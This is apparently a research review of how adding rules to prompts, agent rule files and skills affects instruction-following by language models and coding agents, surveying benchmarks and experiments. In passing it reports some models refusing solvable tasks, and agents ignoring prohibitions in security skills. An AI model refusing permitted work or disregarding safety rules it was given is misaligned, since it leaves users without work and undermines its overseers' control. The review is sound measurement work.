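Some of the low scores reflect how the models produced their answers. When Vasileva raised Claude Opus 4.7's output limit from 4,096 to 16,384 tokens, the model rose from tenth place to second, because its reasoning had been using up the space for the answer. About half of the failures by GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4 Pro on solvable tasks were refusals. Gemini 3.1 Pro put its answer inside the required tags in only 47% of responses. For the rest, the program scored the whole response, which could include the model's reasoning, and this may partly explain Gemini's steep decline.

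The programs could also be too lenient. Of the responses that passed a constraint requiring code blocks, 82.4% contained empty ones.

Even a perfectly attentive writer would find 12 of these constraints hard to satisfy at once. Length constraints allowed only 40 to 60 words, and at 12 constraints the program rejected about 98% of random combinations as impossible. The remaining combinations had a solution, but probably not many. Vasileva attributes the decline to the number of constraints and not to conflicts between particular pairs, because failing one constraint barely predicted failing another in the same response. But the fact that failures were nearly independent does not show that each constraint stayed as easy to satisfy when others were added.

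### Why the ceilings differ

These tests suggest ceilings of about six, about 38 and several thousand instructions. The age of the models explains part of this range, but it doesn't explain why GPT-5.5 scored 99% with 5,000 instructions and 53% with 12.

Most of that gap probably comes from what each instruction demands. Vasileva's test includes a keyword constraint much like those in IFScale, so we can compare it with other kinds of constraint using the same models and scoring. When given only one constraint, models included the required keywords 98% of the time and wrote the exact number of paragraphs 100% of the time. Averaged over all list lengths, they met the keyword constraint 80% of the time but the paragraph constraint only 40%. Relative to their initial levels, success rates fell about twice as fast for constraints on structure and order as for constraints on words.

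With a list of keywords, the prompt states exactly what must appear, the model can take the items one at a time, and nothing written later can undo a word already in the report. A required paragraph count isn't settled until the last line, and a change made to satisfy another constraint can break it. The room available also matters, because a report can grow to hold 5,000 required words, whereas 12 constraints on 50 words must all be met in the same few sentences. Eliav's essays were also limited to a fixed range of lengths, and almost none followed all 80 rules.

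A prohibition has to hold throughout the text, and in Vasileva's test, how much it weakened as constraints were added depended on what it banned. A ban on a single word held up better than almost any other constraint, succeeding 98% of the time alone and 87% with eight or more constraints, presumably because most texts would not have contained the word anyway. A ban on a letter succeeded only 47% of the time alone and 45% with eight or more, so it was hard to follow from the start but barely affected by the length of the list. A rule against editing generated files would behave like the word ban on most tasks, since the agent has no reason to open those files, but more like the letter ban on a task where editing one is the quickest fix.

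None of the three tests includes conditional rules whose trigger the model has to recognise for itself. An agent told to update the documentation whenever it changes a public function, for example, has to notice during other work that it has changed one. In IFScale, every word is required from the start. In Kutomanov's test, the word that triggers a rule is printed in the rule itself, so the model only has to match it. Vasileva tested only constraints that all apply at once and left conditional ones to later work. A model could therefore include 5,000 keywords and still miss a rule because it didn't recognise when the rule applied. But if a model can find and use thousands of separate items in a prompt, it is less likely to overlook a rule merely because there are 40 others.

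*LIFT* (2026), published in October, comes closest to isolating the effect of other rules on current kinds of model. It had models write documents in which constraints applied to particular sections. It kept the number of constraints in each section fixed and added more elsewhere in the document. If a long list makes models follow every rule in it less, a section's score should fall even though nothing about that section has changed.

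The strongest models' section scores hardly fell as the number of constraints elsewhere rose. Each step up in that number left Kimi K3's scores almost unchanged and lowered GPT-5.5's by about 1.5%. GPT-5 nano, a much smaller model, lost about 5.5% per step. Its scores depended more on how many constraints needed a judge model than on how many a program could check, so tests that use only instructions a program can check may understate the decline in weaker models.

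The strong models' resistance to distant constraints did not help them on tasks where the constraints were not divided among sections. So for these models, the number of rules that apply to the same piece of work seems to matter more than the total number of rules. If so, adding a release-notes rule to an instruction file should have little effect on an agent's compliance with a rule about database access, but adding a tenth rule on how to write a function could reduce compliance with the other nine.

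## How instructions interfere with one another inside a prompt

Researchers have proposed four explanations for why adding a rule could weaken compliance with an existing one: all the text in a prompt shares the model's attention, the model may confuse similar items, some rules conflict, and rules compete with the task itself. Tests of what models write can support or weaken each explanation, but claims about what happens inside a model also need measurements of its internals, and few exist.

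### Shared attention

Attention dilution is the idea that rules lose influence as a prompt grows because the model spreads its attention over more text. A language model writes one token at a time. For each one, components called attention heads give a weight to every token already in the context, and the model draws on those tokens in proportion to their weights. Within each head the weights add up to 1, so any weight given to a new rule must come from other text. If a head divided its weight evenly, a 20-token rule would get 2% of it in a 1,000-token prompt but only 1% in a 2,000-token prompt.

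Real attention heads divide their weight unevenly and recompute it for every token. A head can put nearly all of its weight on a few relevant words and almost none on an unrelated rule. So dilution is possible in principle, but its size has to be measured.

*Prompt Complexity Dilutes Structured Reasoning* (2026) reports that a reasoning framework worked less well in a 60-line prompt than in a 10-line one. The paper proposes competition for attention as the cause, which is plausible but was not measured. The longer prompt also included instructions to lead with specifics and use at most 30 words, and either instruction could have cut the reasoning short even without competition for attention.

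Experiments that change attention directly give better evidence. *Instruction Following by Principled Boosting Attention of Large Language Models* (2025) describes methods that improve compliance by increasing the model's attention to instructions as it writes. These methods show that attention affects compliance, but not that each rule in a long list gets too little of it.

One measurement suggests that instructions may instead draw attention away from the task. *On the Paradoxical Interference between Instruction-Following and Task Solving* (Qi, Peng and colleagues, 2026) started with problems that a model had already solved. It derived five rules that each correct answer already met, for example about its length or a word it contained, and had the model solve the problem again with those rules added. On maths problems in seven models, the rules were more prominent among the tokens that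 received the most attention when the model got the problem wrong. The difference between wrong and right answers grew towards the end of the answer. But the extra attention to the rules could also be a symptom of an answer that had already gone wrong.

Other work on model internals is only suggestive. Kutomanov cites a study by Gong and Zhang in which small transformers (the type of network behind language models) spread their attention more widely when a memory test required them to recall items from further back. Harada and colleagues could not explain the declines they measured and proposed attention and internal activations as subjects for later work. None of these studies measures attention to one fixed rule as more rules are added, which would test dilution directly.

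*Instruction Stacking Collapse* (Anand and Chattaraj, 2026) tested three models on 20 instructions, then on the same instructions padded with extra words. With the padding, Claude Sonnet 4.6's compliance fell from 63% to 49%, while GPT-5-mini and Gemini 2.5 Flash complied very slightly more. But reordering the instructions also lowered Sonnet's compliance, to 50%, so Sonnet may have been sensitive to any change in the prompt rather than to its length.

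### Similar items

*Unable to Forget* (Wang and Sun, 2025) adapts a memory test from psychology. The model reads a stream of updates such as "visual art: Pollock", "tools: plunger" and "visual art: Basquiat", then has to give the last value listed for each category. The earlier values serve only as distractions. The main test has 46 categories with between 3 and 400 updates each, in mixed order.

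Accuracy fell roughly in line with the logarithm of the number of updates, or

accuracy ≈ *a* − *b* log₂ *u*,

where *u* is the number of updates per category, and *a* and *b* depend on the model. Each doubling therefore costs about the same number of percentage points, and going from 10 to 20 updates does as much damage as going from 100 to 200. Larger models lost less per doubling. At 400 updates, the largest models still had fairly high accuracy, while nearly all the mid-sized ones had fallen to zero. The size of a model's context window did not predict how well it did.

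The errors suggest confusion between similar entries. With few updates, a wrong answer was usually a value from just before the correct one. With more updates, the wrong answer came from much earlier in the stream, and under the heaviest load models also gave values that had never appeared. Telling a model to forget the earlier updates barely helped, and its errors then clustered around that instruction. It worked much better to insert a fake exchange in which the assistant seemed to have already answered a question about the earlier updates. With that exchange, Gemini 2.0 Flash did as well after 150 updates as it normally did after 30 to 45.

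To rule out length as the cause, Wang and Sun also kept the stream the same length and changed only how many categories the model had to report. Llama 4 Maverick was almost perfect with two categories but got less than 5% right with all 46. Neither the length nor the number of similar entries changed, so this experiment measures the effect of answering more questions at once. Wang and Sun argue that similar entries and additional questions use up the same limited capacity, because the curves have the same shape.

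Similar rules in a rule file usually all remain in force, whereas every entry in this test except the last is obsolete. The test most closely resembles a context containing several old versions of an instruction, such as successive changes to a port number. An agent might also confuse a two-space indentation rule for one folder with a four-space rule for another, but Wang and Sun did not test that. They finished their experiments in May 2025, so today's models may be less affected.

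### Conflicting pairs

A list of *n* rules contains *n*(*n* − 1)/2 pairs, which is 45 pairs for 10 rules and 4,950 for 100. If 1% of pairs conflicted, a list of 10 would contain 0.45 conflicts on average and a list of 100 about 50. The chance that a given rule conflicts with at least one other would rise from about 9% to 63%. These figures assume that conflicts occur at random, but people try not to contradict themselves when they write rules. Still, few will compare a new rule with 99 old ones.

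Some professional prompts contain contradictions. In *Arbiter* (2026), Mason examined the system prompts of Claude Code, Codex and Gemini's command-line agent and labelled 21 patterns of interference by hand. In one kind of contradiction, a prompt requires a to-do list tool in one section and forbids it in another. *Imperative Interference* (2026) points out that Mason analysed the text of the prompts, not how agents behave under them. McMillan tested agents' behaviour by planting a contradiction in a rule file.

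Anand and Chattaraj measured how conflicts affect behavior, using 22 instructions that programs could check. Of the 231 possible pairs, 15 were logically impossible, such as a maximum of 50 words and a minimum of 150. For the others, they compared how often a model followed both instructions with the product of its success rates on each. Models did significantly worse than the product predicted on about 12% of these pairs. This figure is approximate because the reported confidence interval, 4.6% to 11.6%, does not include it. For example, no response had both exactly five bullet points and a section on assumptions, perhaps because the assumptions became extra bullet points.

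Much of the trouble came from an instruction to return output in JSON, a strict data format, which was incompatible with nine other instructions. A model may therefore break more instructions by following it than by ignoring it. In one example with eight instructions, GPT-5-mini returned valid JSON but failed four others, including a required heading and a closing summary line. With 20 instructions, GPT-5-mini followed 20% and Claude Sonnet 4.6 followed 60%. Differences in whether the models followed the JSON instruction could account for part of that gap.

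These scores also understate how well the models could follow a consistent list. Anand and Chattaraj drew the instructions at random without removing contradictions, so a list of 20 contained, on average, about 12 pairs of instructions that could not both be followed.

When two rules cannot both hold, models seem to follow the easier one. Vasileva gave 15 models 444 impossible prompts. When one rule banned a letter and another required a word containing it, the models included the word 73% of the time and never avoided the letter. When one rule banned digits and another required numbers with a given sum, they avoided digits 91% of the time and never produced the sum. When given each rule alone, the models followed the ones they had favored at least 98% of the time and the others less than 50% of the time. If agents behave the same way, they could follow a trivial formatting rule instead of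 a demanding safety rule.

In Vasileva's solvable prompts, failures were nearly independent, and the strongest links were between constraints that depended on the same feature of the text. For example, a response with the wrong number of sentences failed every constraint that depended on the sentence count. One mistake can therefore break several rules that do not conflict.

Elder, Duesterwald and Muthusamy (2025), in *Boosting Instruction Following at Scale*, looked for "soft conflicts", pairs of instructions that are difficult but possible to satisfy together, such as writing at least 300 words and never repeating a word. They attached two to ten instructions to each of 538 questions, after screening out direct contradictions. Llama 3.3 70B's compliance with individual instructions fell from 88% to 66%. To score a list for conflict, they tested a model on each pair of instructions separately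 and counted how often it missed at least one of the two. They then added up the results for all pairs and divided by the number of instructions.

The average score rose from 0.24 for two instructions to 2.03 for ten, and Elder and colleagues conclude that growing conflict explains part of the decline, but the scores do not establish this. Each instruction has one partner in a list of two and nine in a list of ten, and the score per partner stays at about 0.23, so the typical pair was no harder to follow in the longer list. The score also counts instructions that are hard on their own. If a model follows each of two instructions 88% of the time and its misses are independent, it will miss at least one in 23% of responses even if the instructions do not conflict. Conflict does have some effect on the score, which was 18% higher for ten instructions without the screening.

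Elder and colleagues also tested whether a model could repair its own answers. Llama wrote five revisions of each answer, and a judge model chose the best. With ten instructions, this raised compliance from 66% to 70%. When programs chose the best revision, compliance reached 75%, so about half of the possible gain was lost to the judge's mistakes. Llama could follow some of the instructions it had missed the first time, but a quarter of all instructions remained unmet even with perfect selection.

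Retries can also show whether failures are random. Vasileva gave three models five attempts at each prompt and counted a success if any attempt satisfied every constraint. If failures had been independent across attempts, the success rate should have risen by up to 51 to 54 points. It rose by at most 22 to 24, so the same prompts tended to fail repeatedly. Some combinations of constraints seem to be persistently hard for a model, even when a solution exists.

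### Competition with the task

Mittal (2026), in *Did You Forget What I Asked?*, added a second task to each of 90 writing prompts that contained one formatting rule. Without the second task, o4-mini, DeepSeek-V3.1 and Llama 3.3 70B followed the rule in 86% to 89% of responses. When the second task was five arithmetic problems, they followed it in 67% to 72%.

Compliance fell most for rules about how the answer should end. A single arithmetic problem lowered DeepSeek's compliance with a required ending by 50 points, and that of the other two models by 17. Compliance with bans on commas or particular words hardly fell. Mittal attributes the difference to the fact that a ban applies at every word, while an ending requires the model to act on an instruction it read hundreds of tokens earlier. There were only six prompts for each type of rule, so the ranking is more reliable than the exact figures.

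In many of the failures, the model may simply have taken the rule to cover only the first of the two tasks. One prompt asked for a rap that finished with "Peace!" and nothing after it, and then for a summary of a news article. The model ended the rap correctly and then wrote the summary, which counted as breaking the rule. Mittal read 187 responses in which a model completed the second task but broke a rule it had followed without that task, and classified 169 of them as keeping the rule in one part of the answer and dropping it in another. An agent could make the same mistake with a rule whose scope is unclear.

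A more prominent version of the rule, with a reminder at the end of the prompt, brought compliance to between 90% and 100%. But this version also left out the original writing task, so there was less to do and less doubt about what the rule covered. In a separate test with one to five rules, adding only the reminder raised the share of responses that followed every rule by just 2 to 6 percentage points on average, and in some conditions the share fell.

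Rules can also reduce accuracy on the task itself. Mittal reports that o4-mini's accuracy on one arithmetic problem fell from 93% to 86% with a formatting rule. Mittal also reports a fall from 93% to 27%, but that compares one problem without the rule to three problems with it.

Qi and colleagues measured this effect by adding rules that the models' original answers had already met. With five such rules, Claude Sonnet 4.5 still solved 97% of the maths problems it had solved before, 93% of the programming problems and 85% of the questions that required several facts. GPT-4.1 mini solved only 51% of the programming problems it had solved before. Some of the loss comes from changing the prompt, whether or not the change adds rules. Six smaller models lost about 11 points in maths with the rules, and about 5 when the researchers reworded the problems to the same length without adding rules.

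In another of their tests, eight models had to include between 1 and 16 required words in their maths solutions. They included more than 94% of the words on average, but solved only 84% of the problems. Most of the loss of accuracy came from the first five required words. A test that checked only whether the models included the words would have missed this loss.

### The order of the rules

Reordering a list can change which rules a model follows. Li, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Control Large Language Models via Divide and Conquer*, shuffled lists of 3 to 20 words that models had to include. GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 included words near the start of the list more often, while Llama 2 7B included those near the end more often. (The paper's text says Llama 3 8B did the same as Llama 2 7B, but its plotted results show the opposite.) *Deconstructing Instruction-Following* (2026) found a similar split.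 Llama, Qwen3 and DeepSeek models followed early constraints more reliably, while Claude and Gemini models followed later ones more reliably.

Compliance also depends on where the harder instructions appear. In *Order Matters*, Zeng, He and colleagues (2025) ranked constraints by how often models failed them, then arranged the same seven constraints in 12 different orders. Most models did best with the hardest first. For Llama 3 8B, average compliance rose from 53% with the easiest first to 61% with the hardest first. Compliance with rules about which language to use rose from 28% to 67%, while compliance with rules about content, which were easier, fell from 81% to 75%.

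Zeng and colleagues also estimated how strongly each constraint influenced the output by calculating how sensitive the output was to its words. This influence changed with the order of the constraints and tracked compliance. This is some evidence of a link between position, internal processing and behavior, but the models were mostly small and are now old.

Other tests found little effect of position, and no single order is best for every model. Elder and colleagues saw no consistent pattern across five models, and in Vasileva's test, position barely correlated with success.

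### Predictions for one more rule

Suppose an agent's rule file says to run the tests before every commit. Its owner could add an irrelevant rule (use British spelling in release notes), a similar rule (run the type checker before every release), or a conflicting rule (commit small fixes immediately). How these additions affect the agent's compliance with the testing rule would depend on which of the four causes is responsible.

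| Cause | Irrelevant rule | Similar rule | Conflicting rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shared attention | Slight loss | Slight loss | Slight loss |
| Similarity | No change | The agent may mix up the two | A mix-up if one was meant to replace the other |
| Conflict | No change | No change | The agent may skip the tests when both rules apply |
| Competition with the task | No change unless the rule applies to the same work | Loss when both apply | Loss when both apply |

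*LIFT* measured small losses when it added constraints elsewhere in a document, which suggests that dilution is weak in the strongest models. If dilution were the main cause, deleting one rule would help about as much as deleting any other of the same length. But if conflict is the main cause, an owner could delete fifty harmless rules and see no improvement until they delete the one that contradicts the rule about tests.

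## What tests of rule files in coding agents show

In *Instruction Adherence in Coding Agent Configuration Files*, McMillan gave Claude Code the same very simple rule in files of 25 to 500 lines and found that file length made no detectable difference to how often the agent followed it. Even in the shortest file, the agent followed the rule only 60% of the time, so something other than length causes many of the misses.

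### One rule in files of 25 to 500 lines

The rule required the agent to begin the body of every function it wrote or changed with the comment "// @tracked". The stated reason was an internal code-audit system. After each session, a script checked every new or changed function for the comment. A comment doesn't affect how a program runs, and a model is very unlikely to add this one by chance. In sessions without a rule file, the models put it in none of the 1,669 functions they wrote.

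McMillan ran 1,650 sessions, which produced 16,050 functions. Most sessions used Claude Sonnet 4.6 and a small template for web applications. McMillan tested each version of the instructions in 50 sessions, ten for each of five coding tasks. The versions varied in the length of the file, the rule's position, the number of instruction files and whether a second file contradicted the rule.

| What varied | Versions compared | Functions with the marker |
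|---|---|---|
| Length of the file | 25, 100, 250, 500 lines | 60.0%, 65.2%, 67.7%, 64.0% |
| Position in a 250-line file | Line 2, 63, 128, 187, 250 | 67.7%, 63.2%, 64.0%, 64.0%, 61.8% |
| Number of instruction files | One, two, four | 67.7%, 68.2%, 61.7% |
| Contradicting rule in a second file | Absent, present | 63.7%, 64.1% |

None of these differences was statistically significant. Length also did not matter more when the rule was in the middle or at the end of the file.

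A study can also fail to find an effect because it is too small, so McMillan calculated Bayes factors, which compare how probable the results would be if an effect existed with how probable they would be if it did not. For length, the factor was 0.096, so the results were about ten times more probable if length had no effect. For the contradicting rule, it was 0.053, so the results were about 19 times more probable if the rule had no effect.

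These ratios depend on how large an effect the alternative hypothesis assumes. Small observed differences are stronger evidence against a hypothesis that predicts large differences than against one that predicts modest ones. With the smallest assumed effect that McMillan tried, the ratio for length fell to about 5 to 1. McMillan also modelled length as a single trend, so the Bayes factor gives little evidence about a drop that begins only beyond a certain length.

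The evidence on position and the number of files is weaker. Compliance was 5.9 percentage points lower with the rule on the last line than near the top, with a margin of error of about 5.9 points, so the true drop could be anything from zero to nearly 12 points. McMillan's conclusion that the study rules out effects of more than about 6 points for both factors is therefore too strong.

Surprisingly, the contradicting rule had no effect. It told the agent never to put ordinary comments inside a function body, so every marked function broke that rule. Anthropic warns that Claude may choose arbitrarily between two contradictory instructions, but if it had done so here, compliance should have fallen well below 64%. Perhaps Claude treated the marker as a specific exception to a general preference for clean code. The marker rule also used the word "MUST" and gave a reason. Two equally specific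 rules might interfere with each other more.

### How far the result reaches

The study had a 70% chance of detecting a 10-point effect of file length on compliance, and at least a 98% chance of detecting a 15-point effect. Compliance was 4 points higher with the longest file than with the shortest, which makes a large decline unlikely, but longer files could still lower compliance by a few points.

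The content of the added lines is a more important limit. McMillan wrote them to cover topics that an earlier survey had found in real CLAUDE.md files, but did not copy them from any project. McMillan also didn't score the agent on the other instructions or vary their number separately from the length of the text. The study therefore shows what happens when a file grows roughly as real files do, but not what would happen if ten more rules applied to every function.

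*LIFT* suggests that this difference matters, since adding constraints elsewhere in a document hardly affected the strongest models. A follow-up to McMillan's study could test this directly by comparing the effect of adding nine more requirements for function bodies with the effect of adding nine rules about something else.

The marker rule is also unusually easy to follow. It takes one line to write, applies to every function and is unambiguous. McMillan contrasts it with rules such as never changing a database schema without updating the migration (the script that converts existing data). That rule applies only when the schema changes and requires a separate task, so a longer file might affect it more.

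The files in the study were also small compared with the context window. McMillan estimates that 250 lines take up two to three thousand tokens, so even the 500-line file would have filled about 2% to 3% of a 200,000-token window. Some large projects have files of thousands of lines, and agents could respond differently to those.

McMillan varied the file length only with Sonnet 4.6, which newer models have since overtaken. Overall compliance differed between models, and the more capable model did not always comply more. With the same 250-line file, Opus 4.6 marked 54.9% of functions and Sonnet 4.6 marked 67.7%. Opus 4.7 marked 82.0%, but it ran in a newer version of Claude Code that let the model set how much it reasoned, and 18% of its sessions with a rule file produced a question and no code.

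### Compliance by task and within a session

The task made a much bigger difference than the file did. The last column of this table shows how the odds that a function had the marker changed with each additional function the agent wrote.

| Task | Functions per session | Functions with the marker | Change in odds per further function |
|---|---|---|---|
| Add a reusable button | 1.2 | 84.4% | Too few functions |
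| Add a health-check address | 1.0 | 82.6% | Too few functions |
| Add user login | 16.0 | 72.7% | No clear trend |
| Build an analytics dashboard | 15.0 | 71.3% | −16.9% |
| Restructure a sidebar | 17.5 | 45.1% | −4.5% |

Compliance on the sidebar task was 26.2 points lower than on the dashboard task, although both involved a similar number of functions. The sidebar task was the only one that mainly changed existing code, so the agent may have copied the style of the unmarked functions around it. But the tasks differed in many other ways, and McMillan warns against concluding from one pair of tasks that rules are harder to follow when editing existing code.

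Each further function had 5.6% lower odds of containing the marker, averaged over all the tasks. If that rate held for ten functions, the odds would fall by about 44%, lowering compliance from 80% to about 69%. McMillan noticed this pattern during the analysis and had not planned to test it, so it needs replication. It appeared again with Opus 4.6, and with Sonnet 4.6 in a larger codebase.

The average combines tasks with very different results. Compliance fell steeply during the dashboard task, while during the login task it fell early and then recovered. Compliance also varied with the kind of code. In the files for the dashboard's components, the agent marked 98% of functions that were among the first three it wrote, 66% of those from the fourth to the fifteenth, and 14% of later ones. In files for whole pages and layouts, compliance stayed high throughout. The agent chose the order in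 which it wrote the functions, so the later components may have differed from the earlier ones in ways that made the rule easier to overlook. An experimenter would have to assign the order to tell whether the decline came from those differences or from the functions' position in the sequence.

The agent evidently still had the information it needed in many of the cases where it failed to follow the rule. About two thirds of the sessions with a rule file contained at least one unmarked function, and in those sessions the first miss typically came at the fourth function. After that miss, the agent still marked 55% of the functions it wrote. In the roughly 10% of sessions where it explicitly acknowledged the rule, it still left out the marker 28% of the time.

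### How Claude Code delivers the file

Some of these misses may result from how the harness presents the file. According to *Writing a good CLAUDE.md*, a guide by the software company HumanLayer, recorded traffic between Claude Code and Anthropic's servers shows the file being sent with the note that "this context may or may not be relevant to your tasks" and an instruction not to respond to it unless it is highly relevant. HumanLayer blames this reminder for Claude's tendency to ignore rule files.

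By contrast, the preamble that Xu and Wu reproduced tells the model that it must follow the instructions exactly as written. The October 2026 version of Anthropic's guide to rule files confirms that the file arrives as a user message, but mentions neither the preamble nor the relevance reminder. HumanLayer's observation is therefore the only evidence for the reminder, and Anthropic may have changed or removed the text since.

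If the reminder is still in use, it could make long files less effective even if the model can attend to them without trouble. A file that mostly concerns other tasks would give the model more reason to treat all of it as irrelevant. McMillan's results suggest any such effect is small in files of up to 500 lines, because compliance with the marker rule held up as other material was added around it.

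According to a help article by Anthropic, Claude Code does not reread the rule file from disk on every turn. The file therefore stays near the start of the conversation while the agent's own work accumulates after it. This is consistent with the decline that McMillan saw within sessions, but it doesn't establish the cause.

In one situation, a longer file certainly can make an agent miss a rule. Recent versions of Claude Code cut off rules tied to particular folders or files at a size limit, which is 40,000 characters in a session with a 200,000-token window. The model receives the beginning and a note telling it to read the rest. Until it does, it cannot follow any rule beyond the cut. (The main rule file is exempt from this limit.)

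Rules in separate files also add up, because Claude Code combines the rule files in the working folder and the folders above it. A more specific file does not replace a more general one. When a developer adds a rule for one project, the agent still receives all of the developer's personal rules, including any that contradict the new one.

### Instructions in real projects

McMillan's experiment gives a precise answer about one artificial rule. Voria, Kashiwa and colleagues (2026), in *Do They Do as They Are Told?*, instead checked thousands of real instructions against code that agents had written. They collected 621 versions of rule files from public projects and matched them with changes that Copilot, Claude Code and Codex had committed while each version was in force.

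A language model extracted 14,902 candidate instructions from the rule files. It judged that 6,552 of them were explicit, asked for a concrete action and would leave a trace in the changed files if followed. An instruction to run a style checker doesn't meet the last criterion, because the files may look the same whether or not the agent ran it.

For each remaining instruction, another model wrote ten candidate scripts to check whether a commit followed it, and ten pairs of invented commits to test the scripts. One commit in each pair followed the instruction and the other broke it. The researchers accepted a script if it classified at least two pairs correctly and largely agreed with another script. They obtained scripts for 4,123 instructions, but only 2,053 of these applied to any commit in the collection.

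On average, agents followed each of these 2,053 instructions in 59.8% of the commits to which it applied. But they always followed 54.4% of the instructions, never followed 37.3%, and followed the other 8.3% some of the time.

Part of this split comes from small samples. The median instruction applied to three commits, and about a quarter applied to only one, so those could only score 0% or 100%. But even among instructions with at least five applicable commits, 86.2% were at one extreme or the other.

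Errors in the checking scripts could produce the same pattern. When one of the researchers read 94 accepted scripts, 67 (71.3%) correctly checked what the instruction required. The most common mistake was to treat an example in the rule file, such as a particular filename, as a requirement. A script with that mistake would report a violation in almost every commit. If the scripts for all 2,053 instructions were wrong equally often, about 590 of them would be faulty. In the worst case, those faulty scripts would account for most of the 766 instructions that agents appeared never to follow.

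Other errors made agents' compliance look higher than it was. 62.3% of the scripts marked the instruction as followed when given a commit with no relevant files. Voria and colleagues therefore excluded commits that touched no file of the right type, but a file of the right type can still be unrelated to the instruction. The researchers could not determine whether the two kinds of error cancel out.

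The 59.8% average measures something different from McMillan's results, although the numbers look similar. A script gave one verdict per commit, so an agent that named 19 of 20 functions correctly could get the same verdict as one that named none correctly. The scripts also checked whole files, not just the agent's changes, so an old violation elsewhere in a file could count against the agent. There were also no commits made without each instruction for comparison, so some of the rules that agents always followed may describe what they would have done anyway. McMillan's marker rule avoids that last problem.

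Agents followed instructions about how to write code more often than instructions about testing (63.6% vs. 49.2%). This was the only difference between categories that remained when the researchers excluded instructions with few applicable commits. The study has little evidence on the rules that matter most for safety, since only 18 security instructions reached the final stage.

Voria and colleagues report that the median file had 110 lines, but they did not analyse whether compliance fell as files got longer. A simple comparison of long and short files would be hard to interpret, because the files belong to different projects with different rules. Following the same instruction through successive versions of one file would be a better test. Their data may already be sufficient for this, because each commit is linked to the version of the file in force at the time.

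### The value and cost of following the rules

In *Evaluating AGENTS.md*, Gloaguen, Mündler-Sasahara and colleagues (2026) studied a separate question, whether rule files help agents with programming tasks. They gave four combinations of agent and model the same tasks with and without rule files. They used 300 tasks from SWE-bench, a widely used collection of software problems, and 138 new ones from 12 Python projects whose developers had written rule files. They also had the agents generate rule files for both sets.

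The generated files lowered the share of tasks solved by 0.5 points on the SWE-bench tasks and about 2 points on the new ones. The developers' files raised it by 2.4 points. None of these changes was statistically significant, but the cost of running the agents rose significantly, by 20% and 23% on average with the generated files and by up to 19% with the developers' files.

The agents followed the instructions in the files. They used uv, a tool for managing Python packages, 1.6 times per task when the rule file mentioned it and almost never when it didn't. Part of that difference reflects which projects use uv in the first place, but agents also used it more on the same tasks when they had a rule file. They also ran more tests and searched more of the code, and GPT-5.2 used about 20% more reasoning tokens with the developers' files. Most of the extra work did not help them solve the task.

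Gloaguen and colleagues also grouped their results by the length of the rule file and found no clear relationship with either success or cost. The file's contents did affect cost. Removing the section on testing from the generated files cut GPT-5.2's cost by 21% on the new tasks and 16% on the SWE-bench tasks, with no significant change in how many it solved. This shows that a short instruction can be expensive if it makes the agent do a lot of work. These results measure outcomes, so they are only indirect evidence about compliance.

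The benefit is small partly because generated files often repeat what the agent can find elsewhere. When the researchers deleted all other documentation from the projects, the generated files raised the success rate by 2.7 points on average. The tests also cannot detect some benefits developers want. A program can pass every test while ignoring the project's naming conventions, so an agent gets no credit for following them.

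Khatri (2026), in *Do Context Files Help Coding Agents?*, repeated the comparison with newer models on 17 tasks from three Python projects. Claude Code with Sonnet 4.6 solved 53.3% of its attempts without a rule file and 55.6% with one. Codex with GPT-5.5 solved 58.8% without one and 56.9% with one. The study was too small to establish whether rule files affect success rates, since Khatri estimates it had a 43% chance of missing even a 30-point effect.

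The failed attempts are more informative than these averages. Khatri examined four tasks that an agent had nearly solved and found mistakes in design or logic, not gaps in its knowledge of the project. In one, the agent wrote an entire optimization step but introduced a bug. In another, it knew which arguments the program should reject but connected the check incorrectly. A rule file that described the project more fully would probably not have prevented either mistake.

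One warning did seem to save time. The rule file for opshin, a compiler, included a warning that the full test suite took more than 20 minutes. With the file, Claude ran the full suite an average of 2.44 times per session, compared with 3.67 without it. The average session was also about 23% shorter, at 2,066 seconds instead of 2,689. Khatri found this effect after the main analysis, in only five tasks, and Codex showed no similar saving, so it may be partly due to chance.

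Jarmak (2026) reviewed 164 scholarly works in *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* and found that improving one part of an agent system often fails to improve the finished work. Compliance with a rule file is an example. A longer file can make an agent slower and more expensive because the agent follows it, so a developer may have good reason to delete a rule even if the agent would not follow the remaining rules more often.

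## How larger collections of skills and stored memories affect agents

Unlike the main rule file, most skills and memories reach the model only if the agent opens them or a search program retrieves them. An instruction in a skill can fail because the agent never opens the skill, or because the agent reads the instruction but doesn't follow it. A growing collection could make either failure more common. Rewording a skill's procedure can help only with the second, since an agent that never opens the skill won't see the new wording.

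### Opening a skill and following it

Han, Xu and colleagues (2026) measured these failures separately in *SKILL-USE*. They took 79 real skills, wrote 177 tasks that called for them, and ran eight models on the tasks in both Claude Code and Codex. As in ordinary use, the agent had to open a skill to read its full text.

Each run received three scores. Trigger records whether the agent opened the relevant skill. Compliance is the weighted share of the skill's required steps that the agent carried out, and boundary is the weighted share of its prohibitions that the agent respected. The researchers tried to score only requirements that a strong model would miss without reading the skill, such as limiting requests per user instead of per network address. The table shows the results for three of the models. Its compliance and boundary scores cover only runs in which the agent opened the skill.

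| Model | Harness | Trigger | Compliance | Boundary |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | Claude Code | 97.2% | 62.5% | 72.3% |
| GPT-5.5 | Codex | 96.6% | 49.0% | 70.9% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | Claude Code | 94.0% | 63.8% | 71.0% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | Codex | 88.1% | 62.6% | 72.1% |
| GLM-5.1 | Claude Code | 32.4% | 63.8% | 63.2% |
| GLM-5.1 | Codex | 70.6% | 59.9% | 61.6% |

No model scored above 63.8% for compliance in either harness, so even the best agents missed more than a third of the required steps after opening a skill. GLM-5.1 followed skills in Claude Code as well as Opus 4.8 did, but it opened them only a third of the time. GPT-5.5 opened nearly every skill in both harnesses but skipped many more steps in Codex than in Claude Code.

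Agents also met some requirements without opening the skill. The averages imply that GLM-5.1 carried out about 37% of the required steps in the Claude Code runs where it never opened the skill. Those runs involved different tasks, but the comparison suggests that reading the skill added less than the 63.8% figure implies.

In most categories of skill, agents respected prohibitions more reliably than they completed required steps. The exception was security and compliance skills, where agents in Claude Code followed the required steps reasonably well but had their lowest scores for respecting prohibitions. This is worrying for anyone who keeps safety prohibitions in a skill.

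Han and colleagues repeated the Codex runs with the whole skill inserted into the agent's initial instructions, to find out how much of the problem came from having to open the document. This raised the trigger rate, especially for models that had often left skills unopened and for skills with uninformative names such as "tdd". When an agent used the skill in both setups, its scores hardly differed. Loading the full text therefore helped agents recognise that a skill was relevant, but did little to make them follow it.

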